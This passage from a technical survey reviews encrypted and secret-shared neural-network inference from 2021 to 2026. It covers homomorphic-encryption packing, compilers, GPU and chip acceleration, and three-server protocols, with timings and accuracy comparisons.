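Polynomial approximation preserves accuracy in very deep networks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, replaced the ReLUs and max pooling in ResNet-152 with polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29. In a test on unencrypted ImageNet photographs, the modified network reached 77.52 percent accuracy without retraining, compared with 78.31 percent for the original.

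### The first encrypted ResNet-20

Lee, Kang and colleagues took 14,694 seconds, about four hours, to classify one CIFAR-10 image on a 112-core server. Convolutions took 34 percent of this time, ReLUs 33 percent and bootstrapping 30 percent.

At this speed, they could test only 75 images. The encrypted network classified 68 of them correctly, or 90.67 percent, and the unencrypted network classified 67 correctly. The two networks disagreed on one image. This is good evidence that encryption barely changes the predictions, but the 90.67 percent accuracy has a margin of error of 6.58 percentage points. On 10,000 unencrypted images, the original network reached 91.89 percent.

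The server also computed softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, which required 22 of the bootstraps. Earlier systems had returned the scores and left this step to the client. The group presented the change as a protection against clients who try to reconstruct the network, but it offers little protection if the client receives precise probabilities, because the client can take their logarithms to recover the differences between the scores.

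### Filling the gaps in a ciphertext

The first version stored each channel in its own ciphertext, so it used at most 1,024 of each ciphertext's 32,768 slots, and even fewer in later layers. Some of ResNet-20's convolutions have a stride of 2, so they keep only every second value in each direction. The server computed all the values and multiplied the unwanted ones by zero, which left gaps between the values it kept.

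*Low-Complexity Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) filled these gaps with values from other channels, a method called multiplexed packing. Below is a 4×4 channel after a convolution with a stride of 2, before and after the server adds three more channels. The four channels have the values a to d, e to h, i to l and m to p, in that order.

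| One channel, with gaps | Four channels, multiplexed |
|---|---|
| a · b · | a e b f |
| · · · · | i m j n |
| c · d · | c g d h |
| · · · · | k o l p |

To get this arrangement, the server rotates the second channel by one slot, the third by four, and the fourth by five, then adds all four ciphertexts.

The largest layers in ResNet-20 have 16 channels of 32×32 values, or 16,384 in total, so every layer now fits into one ciphertext and one bootstrap can refresh it. The released code has 18 bootstrapping steps, whereas the first version needed 1,149 bootstraps. The running time fell by a smaller factor, partly because bootstrapping a full ciphertext takes longer than bootstrapping one with 1,024 values.

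The group also fixed a second kind of failure. CKKS slots hold complex numbers, but a CNN uses only real ones, so the imaginary parts should be zero. Small errors build up there, however, and the ReLU polynomials can magnify them until the values explode. According to slides by Lee, Lee and colleagues, this happened in deep networks with a probability of 25 percent. Adding a number to its complex conjugate cancels the imaginary part, so the server can remove these errors during bootstrapping. The group then ran ResNet-110 with 128-bit security.

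*Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compiles the following results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The first row is a later measurement of the 2021 system.

| System | Main change | Processor | Threads | Seconds per image | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lee, Kang and colleagues | Bootstrapping | Xeon Platinum 8280 | 64 | 10,602 | 90.67 |
| Lee, Lee and colleagues | Multiplexed packing | Threadripper PRO 3995WX | 1 | 2,271 | 91.31 |
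| Kim and Guyot, 2023 | More efficient convolutions | EPYC 7402P | 4 | 368 | 90.32 |
| Rovida and Leporati, 2024 | Fewer stored rotation keys | Xeon Gold 5218R | 8 | 426.5 | 91.67 |

Multiplexed packing made inference 4.67 times faster while using one thread instead of 64. Inference still took 2,271 seconds (about 38 minutes), compared with under 0.1 seconds without encryption, according to Seoul National University's *FHE Cheddar Tutorial* (2026).

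The last two rows are hard to compare with each other. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) gives 255 seconds for Kim and Guyot's system and 331 for Rovida and Leporati's. The latter's main advantage is that it uses about 15 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a laptop.

Other groups have changed the packing further. *High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts* (2023) reports a ResNet-20 that runs 4.6 times faster than the multiplexed version. Ebel and colleagues found that Orion's convolutions were 11.2 times faster than multiplexed ones, with only 1.71 times fewer rotations. One reason the speedup exceeds the reduction in rotations is that Orion arranges the weights along diagonals, which allows hoisting.

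HyPHEN combines several packing methods in one network. NeuJeans (2024) optimises convolutions and bootstrapping together. Bootstrapping already moves values between slots and coefficients, and convolutions on coefficients can avoid rotations, as in Cheetah.

Bootstrapping remains the slowest step even with better packing. Li and colleagues report that it takes 72.6 percent of the running time in the multiplexed system and 82.3 percent in Kim and Guyot's.

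### Training networks to need fewer levels

In these systems, an accurate ReLU takes 14 levels and a bootstrap takes another 14, while a convolution with batch normalisation takes two. Replacing ReLU with a simpler activation function therefore saves much time, but the network has to be trained with the replacement.

AutoFHE, from 2024, automatically chooses polynomials of different degrees for different layers, so the network needs fewer bootstraps. Ebel and colleagues tested SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Their networks ran 1.77 times faster on average but lost 2.1 percent in accuracy.

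*PAPER* (Chielle, Alam and colleagues, 2026) replaced every ReLU with a quadratic polynomial and eliminated bootstrapping. To keep values from exploding, as they had in earlier quadratic networks, its training objective penalizes activation-function inputs outside the range from −2 to 2. PAPER phases in this penalty over the first few rounds of training and also clips values to the same range during training.

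Without a strong enough penalty, the accuracy of ResNet-18 with quadratic activations fell to between 11 and 15 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent. With a strong enough penalty, it reached 93.73 percent, compared with 94.57 percent for ReLU. The accuracy gap is larger on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, ResNet-32 reached 56.78 percent with quadratic activations and 61.37 percent with ReLU.

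The group then reduced the number of levels without changing what the network computes. For ResNet-20, they started from PILLAR, an earlier design that uses polynomials of degree 4.

| Change | Levels for ResNet-20 |
|---|---:|
| Degree-4 activations | 97 |
| Quadratic activations | 78 |
| Merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers | 59 |
| Moving constant factors into other layers | 39 |
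| Rescaling after every second multiplication | 20 |

The fourth step moves the activation function's leading coefficient into the next layer's weights. For example, 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.1 equals 0.25(x² + 2x + 0.4), so the server computes only the part in brackets and multiplies the next layer's weights by 0.25 in advance. This saves one multiplication, and therefore one level, per activation.

The last step makes each prime in the modulus about twice as long, so that each covers two multiplications. The number of multiplications doesn't fall, but operations are faster because the server has half as many primes to process.

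Chielle and colleagues compared PAPER with AutoFHE and the multiplexed system on a machine with two 64-core processors. The table gives PAPER's results for single networks and for pairs of networks whose scores the server averages. The second network in each pair fits into unused slots.

| Network and dataset | System | Bootstrapping steps | Seconds | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Multiplexed | 18 | 2,748 | 92.59 |
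| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoFHE, faster | 5 | 1,173 | 91.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoFHE, more accurate | 11 | 2,147 | 92.89 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PAPER, one network | 0 | 314 | 94.01 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PAPER, two networks | 0 | 611 | 95.08 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Multiplexed | 30 | 4,316 | 70.59 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | AutoFHE | 16 | 3,100 | 71.34 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | PAPER, one network | 0 | 1,803 | 73.49 |
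| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | PAPER, two networks | 0 | 3,797 | 77.24 |

On ResNet-20, a single PAPER network is almost nine times faster than the multiplexed system and nearly four times faster than the faster version of AutoFHE. The advantage is smaller on ResNet-32, because the extra levels require polynomials twice as long.

Some of PAPER's lead in accuracy may come from a better starting network or better training, since the group's own ResNet-20 with ReLU reached 94.84 percent, three points more than the network that Lee, Kang and colleagues encrypted. Averaging two networks also improves accuracy with ReLU. A pair of ordinary ResNet-32 networks reached 78.43 percent on CIFAR-100, higher than PAPER's pair.

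PAPER's ResNet-20 needs 170 to 280 gigabytes of memory, and its most accurate versions of ResNet-32 need terabytes. Its encryption settings for ResNet-20 provide 124.4 bits of security, slightly below the 128-bit standard.

In *PRISM*, Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan (2025) chose Softplus, another smooth function similar to ReLU. Their degree-4 polynomial differs from Softplus by at most 0.067 for inputs between −7 and 7, while the best degree-4 polynomial they found for ReLU was off by up to 0.331. The complete system's performance is unclear because the abstract reports 94.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.42 seconds per image, but a table lists 89.65 percent and 17.38 seconds. The network is a custom design with eight convolutions, so neither pair of figures is directly comparable with the ResNet-20 results.

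### Encrypting only the last layers

Pacifo reduces encrypted computation by letting the client run most of ResNet-20. Brutzkus et al. and Chou et al. had used the same approach in 2018 and 2019. For Pacifo, Li et al. trained the network on CIFAR-100, then froze the early layers and retrained the last ones for CIFAR-10. The client runs the frozen layers, which can be public, and the server runs the rest under encryption, with quadratic activations and bootstrapping.

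ResNet-20 has nine blocks of layers. With six of them on the client's side, the server took 135.1 seconds per image on eight threads, and accuracy was 92.58 percent. Moving two more blocks to the client's side cut the server's time to 16.9 seconds but lowered accuracy to 88.19 percent. The client and server exchanged only 10 to 12 megabytes.

Li and colleagues describe their fastest version as over 20 times faster than earlier systems, but those systems encrypt all nine blocks. If every block took as long as each of the three in the slower version, the whole network would need about 405 seconds, close to the 426.5 seconds that Rovida and Leporati's system took on the same type of processor. Most of the speed-up therefore seems to come from doing less computation under encryption.

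The group also timed the slower version with stronger encryption. It took 149.7 seconds at 192-bit security and 256.5 seconds at 256-bit, up from 135.1 seconds at 128-bit.

### Lookup tables in TFHE

TFHE, another fully homomorphic scheme, can compute ReLU exactly. Each ciphertext holds one small number, and the server applies the activation function during bootstrapping by looking up the result in a table.

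Suppose the numbers range from −4 to 3, and the negative ones are stored as 4 to 7. The table for ReLU is [0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The server shifts the table to the left by the encrypted number, without learning how far it has moved, and keeps the first entry, which is 2 if the number is 2 and 0 if the number is −3 (stored as 5). The result is a fresh ciphertext with little noise, so the network can have any number of layers. The same method works for any other function of one small number.

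The lookup table doubles in length with each additional bit, so the network must work with coarsely rounded numbers. TFHE also lacks the packing that lets CKKS process thousands of values at once. The 2016 paper that introduced the scheme reported less than 0.1 seconds per bootstrap. At 0.1 seconds each, the 188,416 ReLUs in ResNet-20 would take over five hours on one thread. Newer software is faster, and the server can process many ReLUs in parallel, but a deep network still needs a very large number of bootstraps.

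Both Li and colleagues and Njungle and colleagues cite a TFHE result by Benamira and colleagues for a small network with 74.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues list its running time as 570 seconds on four threads of a laptop processor. Njungle and colleagues list 2,256 seconds, which is almost exactly four times as long and so may be the time on a single thread. The CKKS systems have been more accurate, and several have also been faster, whichever time is used.

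### Larger batches and larger images

A client with many images can share each ciphertext's slots among them, as in CryptoNets. *High-Throughput Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Channel-By-Channel Packing* does this for deep networks by putting the same channel of several images into one ciphertext. According to Njungle and colleagues, the best version of this method averages 15.76 seconds per image on ResNet-20, in batches of 512, and uses 370 gigabytes of memory. Their own system averages 8.86 seconds and uses 99 gigabytes, but the client still has to wait about 76 minutes for the whole batch.

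A single channel of a large image may not fit in one ciphertext. A 224×224 channel has 50,176 values, while a typical ciphertext has 32,768 slots. The first convolution in ResNet-50 produces 64 channels of 112×112 values, which fill about 25 ciphertexts. The server then has to combine values from different ciphertexts as well as from different slots.

Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *FEnc²* that rotations take about 70 percent of the running time when Orion's packing method is used for single ImageNet photographs. Some rotations line up neighbouring pixels, and others add up channels that share a ciphertext. For 32×32 images, a ciphertext can hold 32 channels, and adding them up takes up to 31 rotations per output ciphertext.

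FEnc² splits each channel so that neighbouring pixels are in different ciphertexts. The server can then add them without a rotation, as in CryptoNets. Splitting the channels too finely would produce too many ciphertexts, so FEnc² calculates the block size that needs the fewest rotations overall. It also merges partly empty ciphertexts after layers that reduce the number of channels.

On ordinary processors, FEnc² ran MobileNet on ImageNet photographs up to 9.43 times faster than Orion and used up to 85 percent less memory. On LeNet, a small network for MNIST, it was up to 226 times faster. Both speed-ups are for the largest batches that fit into memory, so the speed-up for a single photograph should be smaller.

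Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues concluded in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (January 2026) that running time and memory still limit the method to severely reduced networks and datasets. However, individual experiments have used considerably larger networks than ResNet-20. Ran and colleagues tested ResNet-18, MobileNet and SqueezeNet on ImageNet. The largest CNN run entirely under encryption appears to be YOLO-v1, which locates objects in photographs and has 139 million parameters, about 500 times as many as ResNet-20. Ebel and colleagues ran it on images of 448×448 pixels.

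## Compilers, graphics processors and chips for encrypted inference, 2023–2026

Orion took 17.5 hours to run YOLO-v1 on one encrypted photograph, using a single processor thread. Since 2023, graphics processors (GPUs) and other parallel hardware have reduced such times the most. As encrypted networks grew, programming them by hand became impractical, so several groups built compilers that translate ordinary networks into encrypted operations. Both the compilers and the hardware must handle very large amounts of data as well as a great deal of arithmetic.

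### Large ciphertexts and larger keys

A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, which typically have 65,536 coefficients each. The software stores each coefficient as remainders modulo many small primes. Kim, Choi and Ahn (2024), in *Cheddar*, a software library for GPUs, used up to 54 primes, each short enough for a 32-bit word. A full-size ciphertext therefore takes up

2 × 54 × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 28 megabytes.

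The 32,768 numbers inside it would fit into 0.13 megabytes without encryption.

Rotation keys are larger still. With Cheddar's settings, a key consists of four pairs of polynomials and needs 14 extra primes, so it takes up about 143 megabytes. Each rotation distance needs its own key, so 100 distances would require about 14 gigabytes. According to Kim and colleagues, the keys for bootstrapping alone take up dozens of gigabytes.

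Multiplying two polynomials of this length directly would take over four billion multiplications for each prime. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) avoids this, taking only about half a million basic steps per polynomial. Rotations also use the NTT, so the transforms make up much of the arithmetic.

A modern GPU can do this arithmetic faster than its memory can supply the numbers. In *Theodosian*, Choi, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied Cheddar's bootstrapping on an RTX 5090, a consumer card whose 98-megabyte cache is too small to hold even one full-size rotation key. They calculated that the cache's bandwidth alone meant a bootstrap would take at least 8.8 milliseconds, while Cheddar took 22.1. They reduced the time to 15.2 milliseconds by keeping related data in the cache longer and overlapping steps that use different parts of the memory. A newer bootstrapping algorithm reduced it further,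 to 12.8.

### What a compiler has to choose

A compiler for CKKS has to choose how to pack values into slots, how to manage their scale and where to bootstrap. Ali, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HEIR*, point out that these choices interact with the encryption parameters and so affect running time, memory, key size and security. Orion makes most of these choices automatically. It packs values by turning each convolution into a matrix and applying the diagonal method.

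Rescaling introduces error because it divides by a prime that is only close to the scale. Suppose the scale is 1,000, the prime is 997, and the server multiplies 1.5, stored as 1,500, by a weight of 2. If the weight is stored as 2,000, the product is 3,000,000, and dividing by 997 gives about 3,009, which stands for 3.009 instead of 3. Orion determines in advance which prime the server will divide by, so it stores the weight as 2 × 997 = 1,994. The product is then 2,991,000, and dividing by 997 gives exactly 3,000.

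Orion runs the training images through the unencrypted network and records the largest values at each layer. It then inserts multiplications that scale the values down so that the inputs to activations and bootstraps stay in range.

The placement of bootstraps affects how fast inference runs. Suppose a bootstrap leaves ten levels, a convolution uses one and a SiLU activation uses seven. After one convolution and one SiLU, two levels remain, which is enough for the next convolution but not the next SiLU, so the server has to bootstrap either before or after that convolution. If both options involve the same number of ciphertexts, bootstrapping afterwards is faster because the convolution runs at level two instead of level ten. This plan uses only nine of the ten levels, so the server can also discard one at the start and run the first layers slightly faster.

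Orion builds a graph with a node for each layer at each possible level, weighted by the layer's estimated running time at that level. An edge that requires a bootstrap adds the bootstrap's running time. The shortest path through the graph is the fastest plan. ResNets complicate this because they add each block's input to its output, and the two must be at matching levels. Orion solves each block separately and inserts the solution into the larger graph. For ResNet-20, this took 1.94 seconds and produced a plan with 37 bootstraps, compared with 58 for an earlier compiler, Fhelipe.

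Ebel and colleagues measured the following times on one thread of a Xeon server processor. The accuracies are for the same networks without encryption.

| Network | Dataset | Activation | Bootstraps | Seconds per image | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LeNet | MNIST | x² | 0 | 2.93 | 99.31 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 15 | 337 | 92.83 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 28 | 589 | 94.53 |
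| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 37 | 618 | 93.21 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 19 | 301 | 92.61 |
| MobileNet | TinyImageNet | SiLU | 42 | 892 | 56.31 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | SiLU | 61 | 1,447 | 60.57 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | SiLU | 146 | 14,338 | 73.66 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SiLU | 351 | 32,324 | 76.22 |

AlexNet has 86 times as many weights as ResNet-20 but runs faster, because it has fewer layers and so needs fewer bootstraps. Image size also affects running time. ResNet-20 needs 836 rotations, while ResNet-50, which takes larger images, needs 143,217 and runs for nearly nine hours. The group could run only one encrypted photograph through each ImageNet network. The results matched the unencrypted ones to about eight bits of precision, which is encouraging, but one image per network is too few to establish accuracy. Keys and encoded weights for networks of this size take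 up hundreds of gigabytes, so Orion stores them on disk and loads them as needed.

### HEIR and its limits

Orion compiles only neural networks, and the published version produces programs for a single encryption library. Google's HEIR is a general compiler that supports several encryption schemes, libraries and kinds of hardware. Ali and colleagues designed it to let researchers combine and compare optimisations, which was difficult because most earlier compilers supported only one scheme and one library.

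The programmer marks a program's secret inputs, and HEIR first simplifies the program as if nothing were encrypted. It then replaces ordinary arithmetic with encrypted operations, adds rescaling and bootstrapping, and generates code for a library or an accelerator. In one example, HEIR turns a loop that multiplies eight pairs of numbers and sums the products into one multiplication followed by three rotations and additions.

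Jeremy Kun (2026), one of HEIR's developers, described HEIR's limits in an account accompanying an August post on Google's security blog. A ten-layer convolutional network took 20 minutes on one processor thread, partly because of performance problems Kun had not had time to fix. A much smaller fraud-detection network, with three fully connected layers and no bootstrapping, took two seconds, about 4,000 times as long as without encryption.

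Programmers using HEIR must still specify by hand the range of inputs to each activation function, which Orion determines automatically. HEIR also doesn't yet support every operation in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The fraud detector's settings also include a minimum of 8,192 slots and a budget of 15 levels. Kun says adjusting such settings to trade precision for speed requires expertise in homomorphic encryption.

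The larger demonstrations need 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory and up to 40 gigabytes of keys for each user. Kun estimates that the keys of a million users would fill 512 hard drives of 20 terabytes, at a cost of about $250,000, but at 40 gigabytes per user they would fill around 2,000 drives, or about $1 million at the same price. Loading one user's keys onto a GPU could take hundreds of milliseconds, and the keys would then occupy memory that other users need. Kun is therefore looking only for applications with few simultaneous users, such as a manufacturer diagnosing faults in its customers' factory machines.

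### ResNet-20 in about a second

GPUs can process thousands of coefficients at once and work most efficiently with 32-bit numbers. Cheddar takes advantage of both. Earlier libraries used primes of up to about 60 bits, which require a GPU to combine several 32-bit operations. Cheddar replaces each long prime with two short ones.

Kim and colleagues ran ResNet-20 in 1.50 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. An earlier system had taken 8.58 seconds on the same GPU model. The RTX 4090, a consumer card, can do more than twice as many integer operations per second as the A100, but its 24 gigabytes of memory weren't enough to run the network. On newer GPUs, Choi and colleagues report that Cheddar takes 1.05 seconds (H100) and 0.72 seconds (RTX 5090). Their improvements made Cheddar 1.45 to 1.83 times faster across a range of tasks. A speedup of that size would cut the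 ResNet-20 time on the RTX 5090 to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds.

Larger networks are harder to fit in GPU memory. *Beyond Latency* (2026) used Cheddar to test ResNet-50 on a single GPU, but several layers exceeded the GPU's memory, so their times are estimates scaled up from smaller computations. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several GPUs and compresses the encoded weights of large models by a factor of more than 100 without losing information. Its compiler also merges many short GPU tasks into longer ones, which reduces the time spent starting tasks and moving data between them. On small models, Cerium was 1.25 times faster than earlier libraries on one GPU and 2.25 times faster on several.

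### An AI processor and its baseline

*NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an Ascend 910B4, a processor designed for ordinary neural networks. Its fastest circuits multiply matrices of 8-bit integers, but the encryption uses 28-bit remainders. NPUFHE therefore splits each remainder into four 7-bit digits and expresses the NTT as a series of matrix multiplications.

Memory was again a problem, because the rotation keys for a bootstrap took up 21 of the processor's 32 gigabytes. To speed up multiplication modulo a prime q, the software had stored each key coefficient a with a second number, s = ⌊aB/q⌋, where B is a power of two slightly larger than q. NPUFHE stores only s and recalculates a when needed. For example, if q is 13, B is 16 and a is 5, then s is ⌊80/13⌋ = 6, and rounding 6 × 13/16 = 4.875 up gives 5 again. This halved the size of the keys and reduced the data sent to the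 processor during a bootstrap from 16.9 gigabytes to 2.7. The bootstrap took 0.79 seconds instead of 1.29, despite the extra arithmetic.

The complete NPUFHE system classified an encrypted CIFAR-10 image with ResNet-20 in 9.87 seconds, using 19 bootstraps. Its accuracy was 92.21 percent, compared with 92.41 percent without encryption. The same computation took 810.70 seconds on a CPU, 82 times as long, but the CPU run used only one core and one thread, while NPUFHE used the whole Ascend processor.

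Comparisons depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The next table sets the ResNet-20 times for Cheddar on the A100 (1.50 seconds) and NPUFHE (9.87 seconds) beside several others.

| Baseline | Seconds | Cheddar's speed-up | NPUFHE's speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiplexed packing, one CPU thread | 2,271 | 1,514 | 230 |
| NPUFHE's comparison, one CPU thread | 810.70 | 540 | 82 |
| Orion with ReLU, one CPU thread | 618.2 | 412 | 63 |
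| Rovida and Leporati, eight CPU threads | 426.5 | 284 | 43 |
| Orion with SiLU, one CPU thread | 301.4 | 201 | 31 |
| Earlier GPU system, A100 | 8.58 | 5.7 | 0.9 |

The baseline in the first row is software from 2021, so much of the 1,514-fold speed-up comes from better algorithms rather than the GPU. Kim and colleagues quote a 265-fold speed-up for the earlier GPU system against the same 2,271-second baseline, but it would be 72-fold against Orion with ReLU. Rovida and Leporati's row is probably the most useful for judging NPUFHE, which uses their network design, but even there the CPU ran only eight threads. The rows also differ in activation function and number of bootstraps. Cheddar's 5.7-fold speed-up in the last row is the best evidence of what its programming contributed, because both systems ran on the same type of GPU.

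### Chips built for encrypted computation

A chip designed only for homomorphic encryption could have more suitable arithmetic circuits and faster memory than a GPU. Intel presented one, Heracles, in February 2026. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, Heracles is up to 5,000 times faster than Intel's most powerful server processor on FHE operations. It is about 20 times the size of earlier research chips and has 48 gigabytes of fast memory.

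Intel demonstrated Heracles with a query to an encrypted database, in which a voter checks whether the state recorded her ballot correctly. The query took 15 milliseconds on a Xeon and 14 microseconds on Heracles, which was about 1,070 times faster. This is weak evidence about convolutional networks, because the query is a tiny computation. Orion's faster version of ResNet-20 takes about 20,000 times as long as the query on a Xeon. The chip's memory could hold the bootstrapping keys that NPUFHE uses, but not an encrypted ResNet-50, which needs several hundred gigabytes according to Jayashankar and colleagues.

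Niobium (2026), an American start-up, plans to have Samsung manufacture an FHE chip on its 8-nanometre process. The February announcement gives no measured results.

The Belgian start-up Belfort opened Bel-0, an encrypted language model with about 8 billion parameters, for testing in November 2026. According to Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, it produces about two words per second at more than 600 times the cost of an ordinary model. Generating keys takes an hour, so everyone who tries the demonstration shares a single key, which Belfort stores and could use to read their conversations.

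## Speed from extra trust: more servers and trusted hardware, 2018–2026

In a two-party protocol, each party holds one share of every value, so the two need homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer to multiply. A third server that doesn't collude with the other two makes both unnecessary. A processor with memory that its owner can't read saves even more work, because the network can run there on unencrypted data. Both approaches are much faster than two-party protocols, but each adds an assumption that can't be proved mathematically.

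### Three servers and one short message

In replicated secret sharing, the client splits every value into three shares that add up to it, and gives each of three servers a different pair. The company that owns the network does the same with its weights. After that, neither the client nor the company has to take part in the computation.

To multiply x by y, the servers need the sum of nine products, because

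xy = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃).

Every one of these products uses shares that some server already has, so the servers can divide up the work:

- the first computes x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁
- the second computes x₂y₂ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂
- the third computes x₃y₃ + x₃y₁ + x₁y₃

Suppose they work modulo 100 and want to multiply 7 by 5. The shares of 7 are 90, 12 and 5, and the shares of 5 are 30, 71 and 4.

| Server | Shares of 7 | Shares of 5 | Result |
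|---|---|---|---:|
| First | 90, 12 | 30, 71 | 50 |
| Second | 12, 5 | 71, 4 | 55 |
| Third | 5, 90 | 4, 30 | 30 |

The results add up to 135, which is 35 modulo 100. But each server now has only one share of the product and needs two for the next multiplication. Each server therefore adds a random mask to its result and sends the sum to one neighbour. The three masks add up to zero modulo 100. With masks of 20, 33 and 47, for example, the results become 70, 88 and 77, which are still shares of 35. Without masks, the first server could learn something about the two shares it doesn't have from the second server's 55. The servers generate the masks from keys they exchanged at the start, without sending further messages.

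In a convolution, each server adds up its products before sending anything, so the traffic depends on the number of outputs, not the number of multiplications. The earlier example layer has 2,359,296 multiplications but only 16,384 outputs. With 64-bit numbers, each server sends about 131 kilobytes, plus some more for truncation.

ReLU still takes more communication. The servers treat their shares as binary numbers and add them with a circuit of logic gates to find the sign. In the protocol from *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority*, each server sends one bit per AND gate, while garbled circuits need 32 bytes.

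### From ABY3 to CryptGPU

In 2018, Payman Mohassel and Peter Rindal's ABY3 applied replicated sharing to machine learning. It converted quickly between ordinary shares, which suit convolutions, and binary shares or garbled circuits, which suit comparisons. In SecureNN, from about the same time, two servers instead hold one share each, and the third helps with comparisons by computing on masked values they send it.

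CrypTFlow (2020) built on SecureNN and scaled it to ImageNet photographs. It ran ResNet-50 in 25.9 seconds with 6.9 gigabytes of traffic. CrypTFlow2 has a similar name but is a two-party system.

Protecting against a malicious server is harder. Mohassel and Rindal described versions of ABY3 that withstand one but didn't implement them. CrypTFlow can add this protection with trusted hardware. *FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) presents implementations of both a semi-honest version and one that withstands a malicious server. Replicated sharing helps because two servers hold a copy of every share. When the servers reveal a value, each receives its missing share from both of the others and stops if the copies differ. A malicious server can therefore halt the computation but can't change the answer unnoticed.

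On the MNIST network with ReLU and max pooling, where GAZELLE needed about a second and 70 megabytes of traffic, Falcon needed 0.042 seconds and 0.51 megabytes. The traffic figure for Falcon is apparently per server, since later measurements on other networks found about three times as much in total. Protection against a malicious server raised the time to 0.089 seconds and the traffic to 3.37 megabytes. The increase in time was larger for VGG-16 on TinyImageNet, from 3.15 to 12.04 seconds.

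*CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) runs the whole computation on graphics processors. GPU convolution libraries use floating-point numbers, which represent integers exactly only up to about 52 bits, but the shares have 64 bits. CryptGPU therefore splits each share into four 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces. This would normally take 16 products, but six of them affect only bits beyond the 64th, so ten are enough. Convolutions ran over 150 times faster than on a CPU, and ReLUs about ten times faster.

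These times are for ResNet-50 on one ImageNet photograph over fast connections. For reference, they include the time for Jaguar, the fastest two-party system in the earlier comparison.

| System | Who computes | Seconds | Traffic, gigabytes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CrypTFlow, 2020 | Three servers, CPUs | 25.9 | 6.9 |
| CryptGPU, 2021 | Three servers, GPUs | 9.31 | 3.08 |
| Jaguar, 2026 | Client and server, CPUs | 25.6 | 1.0 |
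| No protection | One GPU | 0.011 | 0 |

CryptGPU is faster than CrypTFlow partly because of its hardware. It also replaced max pooling with average pooling, which needs no comparisons. Jaguar has since matched CrypTFlow's speed without a third server, and it sends less data than CrypTFlow or CryptGPU. However, Jaguar's server has the model's weights, whereas CryptGPU hides them from all three of its servers.

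### Nearly 13 photographs a second

CryptGPU spends much of its time moving data. A ReLU takes several rounds of messages, and in each round the data has to go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network and back. *PIGEON* (Harth-Kitzerow, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the GPU only for convolutions and runs the ReLUs on the CPU. It packs the bits at the same position in many numbers into one processor register, so a single instruction can evaluate 256 logic gates.

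The version of PIGEON that ran entirely on the CPU classified 192 photographs with ResNet-50 in 22.94 seconds, or 8.37 per second. The version that ran the convolutions on a GPU was slightly slower on this network. Changing the addition circuit in the ReLUs raised the rate to 12.7 per second. The usual circuit needs few rounds of messages but a lot of data, while the replacement, which carries digits one at a time, needs many rounds but less data. All 192 photographs in the batch share the same rounds, so the amount of data matters more.

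An unprotected GPU processed 499 photographs per second, about 39 times as many. CryptGPU was almost 850 times slower than unprotected inference, but that was measured on single photographs, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues also tested both systems on VGG-16 with 64-bit numbers, where PIGEON processed 1.77 photographs per second and CryptGPU 0.022.

Large batches are more realistic with secret sharing than with homomorphic encryption, which requires the same key for every image in a batch. Shares don't depend on a client's key, so the servers can batch photographs from many clients. With a fourth server, PIGEON can also tolerate one malicious server, and it processes 5.7 photographs per second with the usual circuit.

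Another design uses two computing servers and a dealer, which prepares random material such as multiplication triples but never sees the client's data. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) uses this design and also makes the weights public, so the linear layers need no messages. Reported times can make systems with a dealer look faster than they are because, as Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues point out, they often exclude the preparation and are measured as if its results were already on each server's disk.

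### What two servers could learn together

Any two servers in a replicated scheme hold all three shares between them, as *CBNN* (2024) states. If they collude, they can add the shares to recover the client's image, the intermediate values and the prediction. In systems that also hide the network, such as CryptGPU, they can recover all the weights too. They wouldn't have to deviate from the protocol, so neither the client nor the third server would notice. They could also do this years later if they had kept their records.

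With a dealer, one computing server is enough. The dealer knows the random numbers that mask the data, and the server has seen the masked data.

Wagh and colleagues argue that laws and reputations can prevent collusion. Their example is a service run jointly by Facebook, Google and Microsoft to detect images of child abuse. They consider the legal rules in this area strict enough to deter companies of that size. An outside attacker would also have to break into two companies instead of one.

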